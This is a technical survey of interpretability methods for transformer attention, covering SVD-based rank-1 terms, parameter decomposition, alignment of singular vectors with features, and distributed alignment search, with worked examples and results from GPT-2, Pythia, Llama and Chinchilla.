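Ahmad and colleagues ran a causal test on the OV terms involved in choosing between "he" and "she". Multiplying a term's write direction by the model's output matrix shows which tokens' scores that direction raises. For example, the write direction of the second-largest OV term of head 9.7 raises the scores of "his" and "he". The term's average reading is 0.115 on prompts that call for "he" and −0.453 on prompts that call for "she".

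The test replaces each term's reading a with a′, its average on prompts of the opposite gender. This adds

(a′ − a)·s·u

to the stream at the last token, after the final layer. The experimenters also multiplied the change by a scaling factor:

| Scaling | "He" predictions that became "she" | "She" predictions that became "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

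Ahmad and colleagues describe the result as flipping predictions with perfect accuracy, but this takes a change two to five times larger than the natural difference between the prompts. Adding a direction that favours "she" over "he" will produce "she" if it is scaled up enough, so the unscaled edit is more informative. On "he" prompts, the unscaled edit moved the logit difference between the right and wrong pronouns from 2.53 to −1.10. On "she" prompts, it moved the difference only from 2.84 to 1.01. If these terms accounted for the entire difference between the two kinds of prompt, the edit should have produced about −2.84 and −2.53 respectively. It achieved about two thirds of the expected change on "he" prompts and one third on "she" prompts.

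The edit enters the residual stream after all heads and MLP layers have run. The experiment therefore measures only the direct effect of the terms on the logits and doesn't test a channel between components.

### From finer nodes to edges

The masks select directions inside components, but not the connections between them. If they keep inhibition term 8.6.2 and several QK terms of mover head 9.9, they don't show whether 9.9 reads what 8.6.2 writes, or which of 9.9's terms reads it. Term 8.6.2 might instead matter because mover head 10.0 reads it. Each term has one mask for all its receivers, so the masks can't keep its link to one head and cut its link to another. The resulting circuit has finer nodes but keeps every connection among the selected directions.

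Masking the links themselves would require far more masks. Franco and colleagues count 10,296 possible edges between components in GPT-2 small, or 658,944 if each edge also specifies one of the receiving head's 64 singular directions, as in ACC++. Specifying one of the sender's 64 directions too would give about 39 million possible links between heads alone, compared with the 37,020 masks that Ahmad and colleagues trained. It would take less compute to train the node masks first and then test only the links between the directions those masks keep.

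Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that analysing each matrix separately may hide behaviour that arises between components, and they suggest studying communication between directions as a next step. They also say that their method doesn't fully establish what each direction causes. It treats singular directions as meaningful units without formal justification, and its masks can't rotate those directions to fit a task better. They tested the method only on GPT-2 small, using short benchmark tasks.

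Two papers from 2026 take rank-1 nodes further. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* splits MLP matrices into what it calls detector-effector units. In each unit, one singular vector detects a pattern in the input, and the other determines what the unit writes in response. The decomposition needs no training and depends only on the weights, so by itself it provides candidate nodes rather than a circuit for a particular task.

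In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) learn the rank-1 terms instead of taking them from an SVD. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They applied it to their own four-layer model with 67 million parameters, splitting its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 terms. About 10,000 of these remained in use after training. A separate network estimates how much each term matters at each token, so the masks change with the text. On average, 205 terms matter at each position.

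VPD also uses a stricter test, counting a term as unnecessary only if the model can do without it no matter which other unnecessary terms are removed with it. Suppose one term adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only tests their joint removal could discard both, even though removing either one alone would change the prediction. VPD can't try every combination, so during training it tries random ones and also searches for the most damaging ones.

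The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the necessary terms active, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had reached after about 12% of its training compute. When the supposedly unnecessary terms were removed adversarially, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and about 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider complete robustness desirable, but these results show that some combinations of these terms matter a great deal.

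They then draw graphs with these terms as nodes, for behaviours such as choosing a gendered possessive pronoun or closing a bracket. An edge's weight estimates how strongly one term influences another, so an edge can link a direction that one matrix writes to a direction that a later matrix reads. Ahmad and colleagues' masks lack this information. However, the edge weights are estimated from gradients, and the trained masks still switch terms on and off rather than the links between them.

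## When singular vectors match the model's features

All the SVD-based methods so far treat singular vectors as meaningful units, but it isn't clear why singular vectors should match the model's features. A feature here is a direction in the residual stream that represents something, such as "this token is a name". Models seem to have many more features than dimensions, which is possible because the feature directions overlap (this is called superposition). The singular vectors of a head, however, are always orthogonal to each other, and a head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 pairs of them.

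In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when singular vectors match a model's features. They count a feature as aligned if it has a high cosine similarity to a singular vector of a head's QK matrix. They didn't study OV matrices, so their results support tracing attention more directly than they support terms such as 8.6.2, which comes from an OV matrix.

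### How a head changes the features it reads

Nobody knows the true features of a trained language model, so Franco and colleagues began with a small network whose features they knew. It has 20 features, each with its own direction in a 10-dimensional space. In each input, a random set of features is active, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The token's vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. The network is an autoencoder that has to recover the strengths from this vector, and training adjusts the directions to make this easier. Without an attention head, the features settle into ten pairs, one per dimension, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions.

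The researchers then added an attention head and trained it together with the autoencoder. In the simplest case, the head had to attend from tokens containing one chosen feature to tokens containing another. After training, the head's QK matrix had a single large singular value, and the corresponding singular vectors pointed along the two chosen features. Those features had also become orthogonal to all the others, which had moved into the remaining eight dimensions.

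The same thing happened with 100 features in 50 dimensions, where the head had to match 20 pairs with target scores from 26 down to 7. All 40 features aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the targets. A smaller run with four pairs showed how the alignment developed. The singular vector for the most important pair settled at around step 1,500. The next one kept moving until about step 4,000, and then its feature abruptly shifted towards a right angle with the first.

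Franco and colleagues attribute this to two parts of the training loss. The attention loss turns the singular vectors towards the features, and the reconstruction loss pushes the features apart, because overlapping features are harder to recover. They prove a limited version of the second effect, which assumes that the head's weights are fixed, one pair is already aligned, and overlap is penalized. Under these assumptions, the next key feature ends up orthogonal to the first, as long as this doesn't make the attention worse.

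It is uncertain how far this applies to a language model, which is trained only to predict the next token, with no separate penalty for overlap. The toy model also has only one head. GPT-2 small has 144, and its residual stream has too few dimensions to give each one a separate subspace. The features that one head reads can therefore be orthogonal to each other, but most of them must overlap with features that other heads read.

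### A singular vector is a detector

A head can also recognise a feature that isn't orthogonal to the rest. Let the columns of a matrix X be the features that can occur in a query token, and the columns of Y those that can occur in a key token. The matrices G_X = X·Xᵀ and G_Y = Y·Yᵀ, which Franco and colleagues call Gram matrices, record how the features are spread over the space. If the head has to match only x₁ with y₁, their theorem gives the trained QK matrix as

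QK = α·(G_X⁻¹·x₁)(G_Y⁻¹·y₁)ᵀ

where α is a positive number. This matrix has rank 1. Its singular vectors are the two features multiplied by the inverse Gram matrices and rescaled to length one.

The difference is easy to see in two dimensions. Let the query features be x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.5, 0.866), which are 60 degrees apart. The Gram matrix has rows (1.25, 0.433) and (0.433, 0.75), and

G_X⁻¹·x₁ = (1, −0.577)

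Rescaled to length one, this is (0.866, −0.5), which is 30 degrees away from x₁ and orthogonal to x₂. Suppose a token contains an amount a of x₁ and an amount b of x₂. Reading along (1, −0.577) gives exactly a. Reading along x₁ would give a + 0.5b, so the head would respond to x₂ as if it were a weaker x₁. The singular vector therefore detects x₁ but points in a different direction from the one an earlier component uses to write x₁.

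This affects any channel defined by a singular vector. If an earlier head writes x₁, projecting its output onto the singular vector leaves (0.75, −0.433), which is x₁ − 0.5·x₂. The later head reads the same amount as before, so editing only that head's input works as intended. But if an experimenter adds the projected signal to the whole residual stream, other heads that read x₂ will read −0.5 of it, even though no component wrote x₂.

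The ideal head would give a score of 1 to the pair x₁ and y₁ and 0 to every other pair, but with more features than dimensions, generally no matrix can do this exactly. Franco and colleagues therefore define the target as the least-squares approximation to the ideal, which is the matrix in the formula. The inverse Gram matrix comes from this definition. The theorem proves only that a head trained to reproduce the target's attention weights must end up with the same matrix, so attention weights alone are enough to recover it.

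The detector and the feature coincide when the Gram matrix is a multiple of the identity, which means the features are spread evenly in all directions. The features don't have to be orthogonal. For example, three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have a Gram matrix of 1.5 times the identity, so each feature is its own detector.

Real features are far from evenly spread. Franco and colleagues estimated the unevenness in GPT-2 small from the 24,576 directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in each layer. Their measure is 0 for a perfectly even spread, and it ranged from 10 to 55 depending on the layer. Their theorem for nearly even features gives a useful bound only when this measure is below about 0.11, assuming both sides are equally uneven, so it gives no useful bound for GPT-2 small.

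They tested this range in the toy model by fixing the features and stretching them all along one random direction, by a factor of up to about seven. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison takes the best of ten orthogonal vectors in ten dimensions, and even a random direction would score about 0.6. Multiplying the singular vectors by the Gram matrix, which turns a detector back into a feature, improved the match considerably. Doing this in a real model would require estimating that matrix first.

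### When one head reads several features

The theorem covers a head that reads one pair of features. Suppose instead that a head has to check whether two tokens contain the same feature, using x₁ and x₂ from the example. The QK matrix that does this exactly has rows (1, −0.577) and (−0.577, 1.667). Its singular values are 2 and 0.667, with singular vectors (0.5, −0.866) and (0.866, 0.5). The first vector is x₁ − x₂ and the second points halfway between the two features, so neither is a feature or a detector for one.

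The same matrix is also the sum of two rank-1 terms that aren't orthogonal, one for each detector:

| Features in the two tokens | Attention score | From the two SVD terms | From the two detector terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₁ | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 1 + 0 |
| x₂ and x₂ | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0 + 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | −0.5 + 0.5 | 0 + 0 |

Both splits give the right scores, but with the SVD, every score depends on both terms, so someone who looked at either term alone would misunderstand the head.

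Alignment can fail even when the features are orthogonal. If a head matches (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally strongly, its QK matrix is the identity, and an SVD can return those two directions or any other perpendicular pair in the same plane, such as (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). When the singular values are nearly equal, the directions are technically unique, but a small change in the weights can rotate them a long way. The error bound that Franco and colleagues use in their proof divides by the gap between singular values, so it grows as the gap shrinks. Their toy experiments with several feature pairs always gave the pairs different target scores, which keeps the singular values apart.

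Duplicate-token heads such as 3.0, which uses a broad set of singular directions, probably have both problems. There is no obvious reason for such a head to match some token identities much more strongly than others. Its whole subspace may be a sensible unit even if the individual vectors are not.

Franco and colleagues also gave the toy head more pairs to match than it had dimensions, with up to ten pairs in five dimensions. The pairs with the highest targets each still got their own singular direction. The head put all the others on the direction with the smallest singular value, so it could no longer distinguish those features and could match one with the wrong partner.

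### Testing for alignment in Pythia and GPT-2

In a real model, Franco and colleagues could test only a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and those features match singular vectors, then a few rank-1 terms should account for the token's relative attention (its score minus the average score of the other tokens).

They tested this on Pythia-160M with a single IOI prompt and 12 heads that earlier work had placed in the IOI circuit. At the end of training, one to four singular directions were typically enough to account for the relative attention. This number had fallen during training, as it had in the toy model. Random contributions can also produce a low count, so the control is more informative. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the contributions no longer became more concentrated over training.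 In some heads, the largest contributions came from directions with some of the smallest singular values, so a few dominant singular values can't explain the result.

The GPT-2 experiment used 128 IOI prompts with varied names and wording. The number of directions was again small for most heads, though it depended on the head's role. The rotation control was run only on Pythia.

These results are evidence against the kind of mixing shown in the table, where every score needs both SVD terms, but they don't show that singular vectors equal the features that earlier components write. In the first two-dimensional example, a single term accounts for the whole score, although the singular vector is 30 degrees away from the feature. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that a few large terms could also come from directions that many features share. They cite other studies in which singular directions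 were interpretable and affected the model's performance, but those findings are also compatible with the directions being detectors.

### Low rank in the weights and low rank in use

A head can use few directions on a given text even if its weights treat many directions almost equally. Wonsuk Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, measured both in five models. For the weights, he computed the singular values of each head's QK matrix. For use, he ran each model on 256-token passages from five books and collected a head's attention scores into a 256 by 256 matrix. He then subtracted each row's average, which doesn't affect the softmax, and computed the singular values of the result. The table gives the number of directions needed for 90% of the variance (the sum of squared singular values) in the median head:

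| Model | Head dimension | QK weights | Attention scores on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 49 | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 38 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 75 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 70 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | 10 |

If all 128 singular values were equal, the weights would need about 115 directions, so the weights favour some directions, but only mildly. The low rank comes mostly from how the head operates on text. Because the weights favour directions only mildly, nearly equal singular values are a practical concern. The shares of variance that Lee reports for GPT-2 imply that neighbouring singular values in the middle of a typical head's spectrum differ by only about 1%.

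The figures for attention scores need some care because a low-rank score matrix may reflect very simple behaviour. An attention sink at the first token, for example, is a single component with a lot of variance. In a LLaMA-3.2-1B head that Lee (2026) examines in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, the first token scored 6.1 above the row average, compared with 1.5 for a token's score with itself. The full matrix also includes scores for later tokens, which the model computes but never uses because a token can only attend backwards.

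Variance is also an imperfect guide to attention, because the ten largest components of the scores capture most of the variance but don't reproduce the attention pattern very closely. When Lee kept only those ten, the attention weights differed from the originals by a median total of 0.31 to 0.46 per row, which means that 16 to 23% of the attention had moved to other tokens. With 40 components, 3 to 7% had moved.

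Lee concludes that the important directions change with every text, so no fixed, low-rank projection can capture most of a head's interaction. This doesn't follow from the flat spectrum of the weights alone, because texts could keep using the same few directions out of many. *SVD-Attention*, by Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), is a more direct test of fixed directions. It scores each rank-1 term of a QK matrix by

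importance = s·√(query variance · key variance)

Here s is the singular value, and the variances measure how much the readings differ between tokens in sample texts. A term with the same reading for every key token can't affect the softmax, so its importance is zero.

In the last four layers of RoBERTa-base, a language model for analysing text, Sanyal and colleagues kept an average of 29 of 64 terms per head. The model's F1 score on a question-answering test, which measures overlap with the right answers, fell by only 0.16 from 83.01. A fixed set of directions can therefore be enough in some layers, at least for one task, but this set is much larger than the ten or so directions Lee found on single passages of text. Cuts in other layers did more harm. In the smaller model MiniLM, cuts in three late layers left an F1 of 55.58 on another question-answering test, while cuts in three layers elsewhere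 left 5.94.

Singular values alone were a poor guide. In layers 4 to 7 of RoBERTa-base, choosing terms by singular value kept about ten more terms per head than the score that uses data, but gave an F1 of 20.73, compared with 59.77. Finding the directions a head relies on requires text, because the weights show only what it can respond to.

### Decompositions that aren't tied to the SVD

One alternative is to give up orthogonality, as VPD does by learning its rank-1 terms. The training loss doesn't require the terms to be orthogonal, so there can be more of them than the rank of the matrix. They must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter for any given input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced an earlier version of this approach.

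As in VPD, a separate network estimates the importance g of each term for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each term by a random number between g and 1, so terms with a lower g can shrink more, and requires the model's output to stay the same. A penalty pushes every g towards zero. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the penalty favours the split into detectors, because a token with only x₁ then needs one term instead of two.

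The method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including one with features in superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues liken VPD to an SVD that has more terms than the matrix's rank, where the terms are chosen for their effects on the rest of the network. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each term by its read direction, write direction and the contexts in which it matters, which is close to a description of one end of a channel.

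These methods decompose each matrix separately, so someone has to match the terms from a head's Q matrix with those from its K matrix. Each term also has rank 1, so a multidimensional feature has to be reassembled from several terms. Bushnaq and colleagues could group terms by eye in their toy models because they knew the right answer, but they note that larger models will need an automatic method.

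Andrew Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a feature and measure how many dimensions it takes up in a head. They collect query vectors q, key vectors k₊ that match the query on the chosen feature, and key vectors k₋ that don't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then compute

ΔC = average of q·k₊ᵀ − average of q·k₋ᵀ

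Anything that contributes equally to both averages cancels. An SVD of ΔC gives the query and key directions for that feature. The feature's rank is the number of singular values needed to capture 99% of the squared norm. The directions for one feature are orthogonal to each other, but they can overlap with the directions for another feature.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads trained to match two known variables. It recovered the rank of both variables as long as the head had enough dimensions for them. When the head had too few, it packed the variables into overlapping directions and the estimated ranks were wrong.

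They then applied it to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. In one experiment, the prompts listed which object was in which box and asked where one of them was. A head can find the right box from the object's position in the list or from its identity. Position usually took up a subspace of two or three dimensions, and identity one of nine or ten. To check that the head uses these subspaces, the researchers swapped the parts of two boxes' key vectors that lay in them. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swaps in random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

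The identity of an object therefore can't match a single singular vector in these heads, though it could lie in the span of several. In another experiment, with heads that pick out items of a requested category, such as fruits or animals, each of five categories had rank 1. The design may partly explain this, because the result for fruits uses only queries for fruits, which probably vary little. Averages over nearly identical queries give a matrix of rank close to 1 whatever the keys look like. Swapping the five-dimensional subspace that covers all the categories moved much, but not all, of the attention between categories, so these heads also respond to something else.

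The main limitation is that a researcher has to name the feature in advance and build examples that isolate it, as with the learned rotations of distributed alignment search. The model may also not use the chosen feature as a unit. Lee and colleagues had defined each variable as a single feature with several coordinates, but the small trained heads split it into independent parts, one for each coordinate, when they had enough room.

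## Learned subspaces as parts of a circuit

A researcher can also learn a subspace from the model's behaviour instead of deriving it from weights or averages. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher first writes a simple algorithm that solves the task and computes some variable along the way. DAS then looks for a subspace of the network's activations that has the same effect on the output as that variable.

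Each training example has a base input and a source input. The network runs on both, and DAS replaces the base activation with

h_base + P·(h_source − h_base)

The activation then has its source value inside the subspace and its base value everywhere else. The target is the algorithm's output on the base input when the variable has its source value. Gradient descent adjusts P to make the network's output after the swap match this target, while the network's weights stay fixed. To keep P a projection, DAS learns a rotation of the activation space and takes a fixed number of the rotated axes as the subspace.

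Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show why the rotation matters. The network takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. It rotates (p, q) by 20 degrees to get the values of two neurons and outputs "true" if these add up to more than 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, giving p its source value should change the output to "true". But copying the first neuron's value from the source gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". Undoing the rotation before the swap gives the right output, because p then has its own axis.

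The score for a learned subspace is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning the objects match in both pairs or in neither. DAS found subspaces for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" in the network's first layer, with an IIA of 1.00. The best score with whole neurons was 0.73.

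In BERT, a language model they used to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS also reached an IIA of 1.00 for a variable that records whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". But a second rotation inside that subspace recovered the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace held those identities, and the rest of the network could compute the relation from them. In the network that compared pairs, the same check scored about 0.5, no better than chance. So a perfect IIA doesn't determine how to label the signal on an edge.

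### Finding the position signal in IOI

In the IOI task, the variable could be the position of the repeated name, either first or second. The algorithm outputs the name in the other position. One training example might be:

| Run | Sentence | Repeated position | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Second | Mary |
| Source | When Alice and Bob went to the park, Alice gave a ball to | First | Bob |
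| Base after the swap | Same as the base | First | John |

DAS trains P to make the model output "John", which is the answer to neither sentence on its own. The different names in the source help isolate the position. Copying the whole activation from a late layer would tend to produce "Bob", and a subspace for the repeated name would bring in "Alice", which doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. Training also needs pairs in which both sentences repeat the second name. For these pairs, the target is still "Mary", so a subspace that always flips the answer would fail.

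Suppose P has a single direction b and acts on the last token's residual stream after layer 8, by which point all four inhibition heads have written their outputs. If b·h is −3 on the base sentence and 2 on the source sentence, the swap adds 5·b to the base sentence's residual stream. Merullo and colleagues made a similar edit when they set the signal of term 8.10.1 by hand. DAS instead learns the direction by gradient descent and takes the new value of b·h from the source sentence.

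The earlier patching results suggest how large the effect should be. When Wang and colleagues reversed the position signal alone, the logit difference fell only to −0.99, presumably because the name signal still favoured "Mary". A learned subspace that lowered the difference much further would probably carry more than position. The DAS loss doesn't discourage such subspaces, since it falls whenever "John" becomes more likely, so they are one source of false positives.

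### Learning the width and the place

In the original method, the researcher has to choose how many dimensions the subspace has. Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, developed for larger models, learns this number too. It gives the k-th rotated dimension a mask

mask(k) = σ((k − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − k)/β)

σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The mask is close to 1 between the boundaries b₁ and b₂ and close to 0 outside them. Training adjusts the boundaries along with the rotation while β gradually shrinks. With boundaries at 0 and 300, for example, dimension 310 has a mask of about 0.45 when β is 50 and almost 0 when β is 1. The soft edge early in training lets gradient descent move the boundary. After training, Wu and colleagues round the mask to 0 or 1.

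They tested the method on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and the model has to say yes only if the amount is within the range, which it gets right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that would all solve the task:

| Variables in the algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
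| Is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two fit the model much better. Their subspaces also carried over to new prompts. A subspace trained on one price range had an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on another. The best IIA for the two-limit algorithm was still 0.83 both when irrelevant text came first and when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False".

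Each variable took up 5 to 10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 of 4,096 dimensions, which is a lot for the answer to a yes-or-no question. Each query, key or value in this model has only 128 dimensions, so a head that uses the variable can respond to only part of the subspace. The width that Boundless DAS finds therefore isn't the width of a channel between two heads.

The locations of the best subspaces suggest an edge. IIA was high around layer 10 shortly after the amount, dropped over the next few tokens, and was high again at the last token in later layers. Wu and colleagues infer that the model checks the limits first and later copies the results to the last token. Attention heads would have to do the copying, but swapping activations at each location separately doesn't identify which ones.

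DAS and Boundless DAS still need a separate search at every token position. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second transformer to choose the positions. Its input is a description in words, such as "the country of a city", along with the target model's activations on the base and source prompts. It decides which tokens to pair up and produces a vector v, which sets the subspace by reflecting a shared set of directions R′:

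R = R′·(I − 2·vvᵀ / vᵀv)

A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the new directions are still at right angles to each other. The researcher still chooses the layer.

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on Llama3-8B with RAVEL, a benchmark in which a swap should change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, and leave the others unchanged. With 128-dimensional subspaces, HyperDAS scored 84.7 out of 100, compared with 76.0 for an earlier version of DAS that always used the last token of the entity's name. A single HyperDAS model for all entity types scored 80.7. The improvement was about 19 points for verbs but less than one for Nobel laureates. Training took about 2.4 times as much compute.

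These subspaces are harder to turn into circuit edges. For cities with three-token names, the best version usually took the attribute from the last token of the source name but inserted it at the second-last token of the base name. If the subspace were simply where the model stores the attribute, the same token should work for both. Sun and colleagues trained a version that treats the two prompts symmetrically, but it scored only 76.9. Because v depends on the prompts as well as the description, HyperDAS doesn't give one fixed subspace that could serve as a channel for the whole task.

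### Restricting the swap to one receiver

All these methods edit the residual stream, so every later component receives the change. An edge needs the narrower edit of the subspace-edge formula, which adds P·(o_source − o_base) to one receiver's input, where o is the sender's output. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, describe the component version, in which the sender's whole output changes. The possible edits are:

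| Signal swapped | Where | Components that receive it directly |
|---|---|---|
| P·h, from all earlier components | Residual stream | All later ones |
| P·o, from one sender | Sender's output | All later ones |
| P·h, from all earlier components | One receiver's input | That receiver |
| P·o, from one sender | One receiver's input | That receiver |

Only the last row tests a single subspace edge. In GPT-2 small, swapping the position signal in the stream redirects mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together. If the swap reaches only the query input of 9.9, the other two still attend to "Mary", so the model may still answer "Mary" even if 9.9 responds as predicted. The final answer is therefore a poor target for training P on a single edge, and the receiver's attention would be a better one. Another option is to learn P on the whole stream, then apply it to one receiver at a time to see which ones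 respond.

Some experiments on attention already restrict a subspace edit to chosen heads. Franco and Crovella removed signals at one head's input, and Lee and colleagues swapped parts of the key vectors inside selected heads. Both groups derived their subspaces from weights and covariances rather than by training on the model's answers. Lieberum and colleagues made a similar edit in a much larger model.

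### Three dimensions in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions in which it has to name the letter of the right option. The 7-billion-parameter version could not do this reliably. In the large model, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) account for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the right letter's logit. Lieberum and colleagues call one group of these heads "correct letter" heads, because they attend from the last token to the letter of the right option and raise its logit.

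To find out what these heads compare, the researchers split each query and key into its average over many prompts and a remainder:

q·k = q_avg·k_avg + q_rem·k_avg + q_avg·k_rem + q_rem·k_rem

The first two terms are the same for all four letters, so they can't help the head distinguish between the letters. The third contained little information about the right answer, which leaves the last, the remainder. Lieberum and colleagues collected the remainders from 1,024 prompts, applied SVD to the queries and keys together, and kept the top three directions, which accounted for about 65 to 80% of the variance.

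They then took two prompts with different right answers. In the correct letter heads, they replaced the query at the last token and the keys at the four letters with versions from the other prompt, compressed to three dimensions. They inserted the resulting attention pattern at the last token only. The compressed queries and keys had the same effect as the full ones, so a small part of the heads' query and key spaces was enough to choose among the four options.

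The number three is less surprising, because the average keys of four letters can span at most three dimensions once their common average is subtracted. In the head with the largest direct effect, they form a tetrahedron. A list with more options could need more directions, as the Laundry List task did in GPT-2 small.

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the subspace represents "the Nth item in a list". To test this, they kept the three directions fixed and changed the prompts:

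| Change to the prompt | Result with the compressed queries and keys |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introduction | Little difference |
| Random capitals in place of A, B, C and D | Recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers in place of letters | Uninformative, because Chinchilla itself did poorly |

When the labels were random capital letters, the keys and most of the queries still pointed in roughly the same directions, but their projections were smaller. The subspace therefore seems to carry information about both list position and the specific letters A to D. The compression of the values generalized even less. Three directions were enough for A to D but worked poorly for other labels, presumably because the values carry the letter that the head copies.

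These results describe the receiving end of an edge. Lieberum and colleagues also found an important sender, head 18 of layer 24, which attends to the text of the right option and feeds into the queries of the correct letter heads. Measuring how much of that head's effect passes through the three query directions would test the edge from both ends.

### Learned subspaces against other units

The list position that Lieberum and colleagues looked for is also a variable in *MIB*, the interpretability benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, its algorithm finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter there. If the base and source prompts differ in both the correct position and the letters, swapping in the source's position should produce the letter at that position in the base prompt, while swapping in the source's answer should produce the source's letter. The benchmark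 also tests two-digit addition, where the variable is whether to carry a one.

One part of the benchmark compares ways of locating such variables in the residual stream. DAS learns new directions, while the other main methods train a mask to select from existing ones. These can be the individual coordinates of the stream, its principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), or features from a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the average IIA across layers as a percentage, with the best layer in parentheses:

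| Variable | Model | DAS | Coordinates | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, science questions | Gemma-2 2B | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) |
| Answer letter, science questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) |
| Answer position, science questions | Gemma-2 2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) |
| Answer position, science questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) |
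| Carry, addition | Gemma-2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) |
| Carry, addition | Llama-3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) |

DAS did best overall, with the highest average in every row except the carry in Gemma. Its lead was much smaller at the best layer, where the masks on coordinates and principal components located the answer letter slightly better than DAS did. Sparse-autoencoder features were no better than plain coordinates overall. For the answer letter in Gemma, the features averaged 70, with 89 at the best layer.

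Swapping the full vector instead of a subspace also worked for the multiple-choice variables in some layers. It did poorly on average because it moves both variables at once, so the hardest part is separating them. IIA depends only on the output and doesn't measure how narrow a subspace is, so a high score isn't evidence of a low-rank channel.

Linear subspaces may not be the best way to locate variables. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers later entries to the benchmark, reports substantial improvements from methods that use non-linear functions in training. DAS allows non-linear transformations in principle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as a search for any invertible transformation that gives each variable its own subspace and puts irrelevant activity in another. But a variable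 found with a non-linear transformation no longer corresponds to a fixed projection P of the residual stream. Attention heads read the stream through fixed matrices, so it would be hard to say which part of such a variable a given head receives.

### Dividing the space without a hypothesis

DAS can test only variables that someone has thought of. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) instead divides the whole space into subspaces using only the activations. Its method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), assumes that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, the previous token can be "the" or "under", but not both. Such features can share a subspace without interfering, while features that often occur together need separate ones.

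Suppose three mutually exclusive features lie in a horizontal plane, and two more lie along the vertical axis. Every activation is the sum of at most one feature from each group. The activations' projections onto the horizontal plane fall on three lines, so each has close neighbours. Their projections onto a vertical plane mix the two groups and spread out, so neighbours are farther apart. NDM learns a rotation that minimises the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within every subspace. It starts with small subspaces of equal size and merges two of them if they share too much information.

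In a toy model with 40 features in two groups of 20, NDM recovered the two groups almost perfectly. For GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn used facts about known circuits. They changed one piece of information in the prompt, such as the previous token or the position of the repeated name in IOI, and swapped each subspace in turn. If a subspace works as a variable, most of the effect should come from that one. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 when a single one has nearly all of it. They consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory. Averaging their five tests gives:

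| Partition | Effect | Effect per dimension | Effect per unit of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Principal components (better ordering) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

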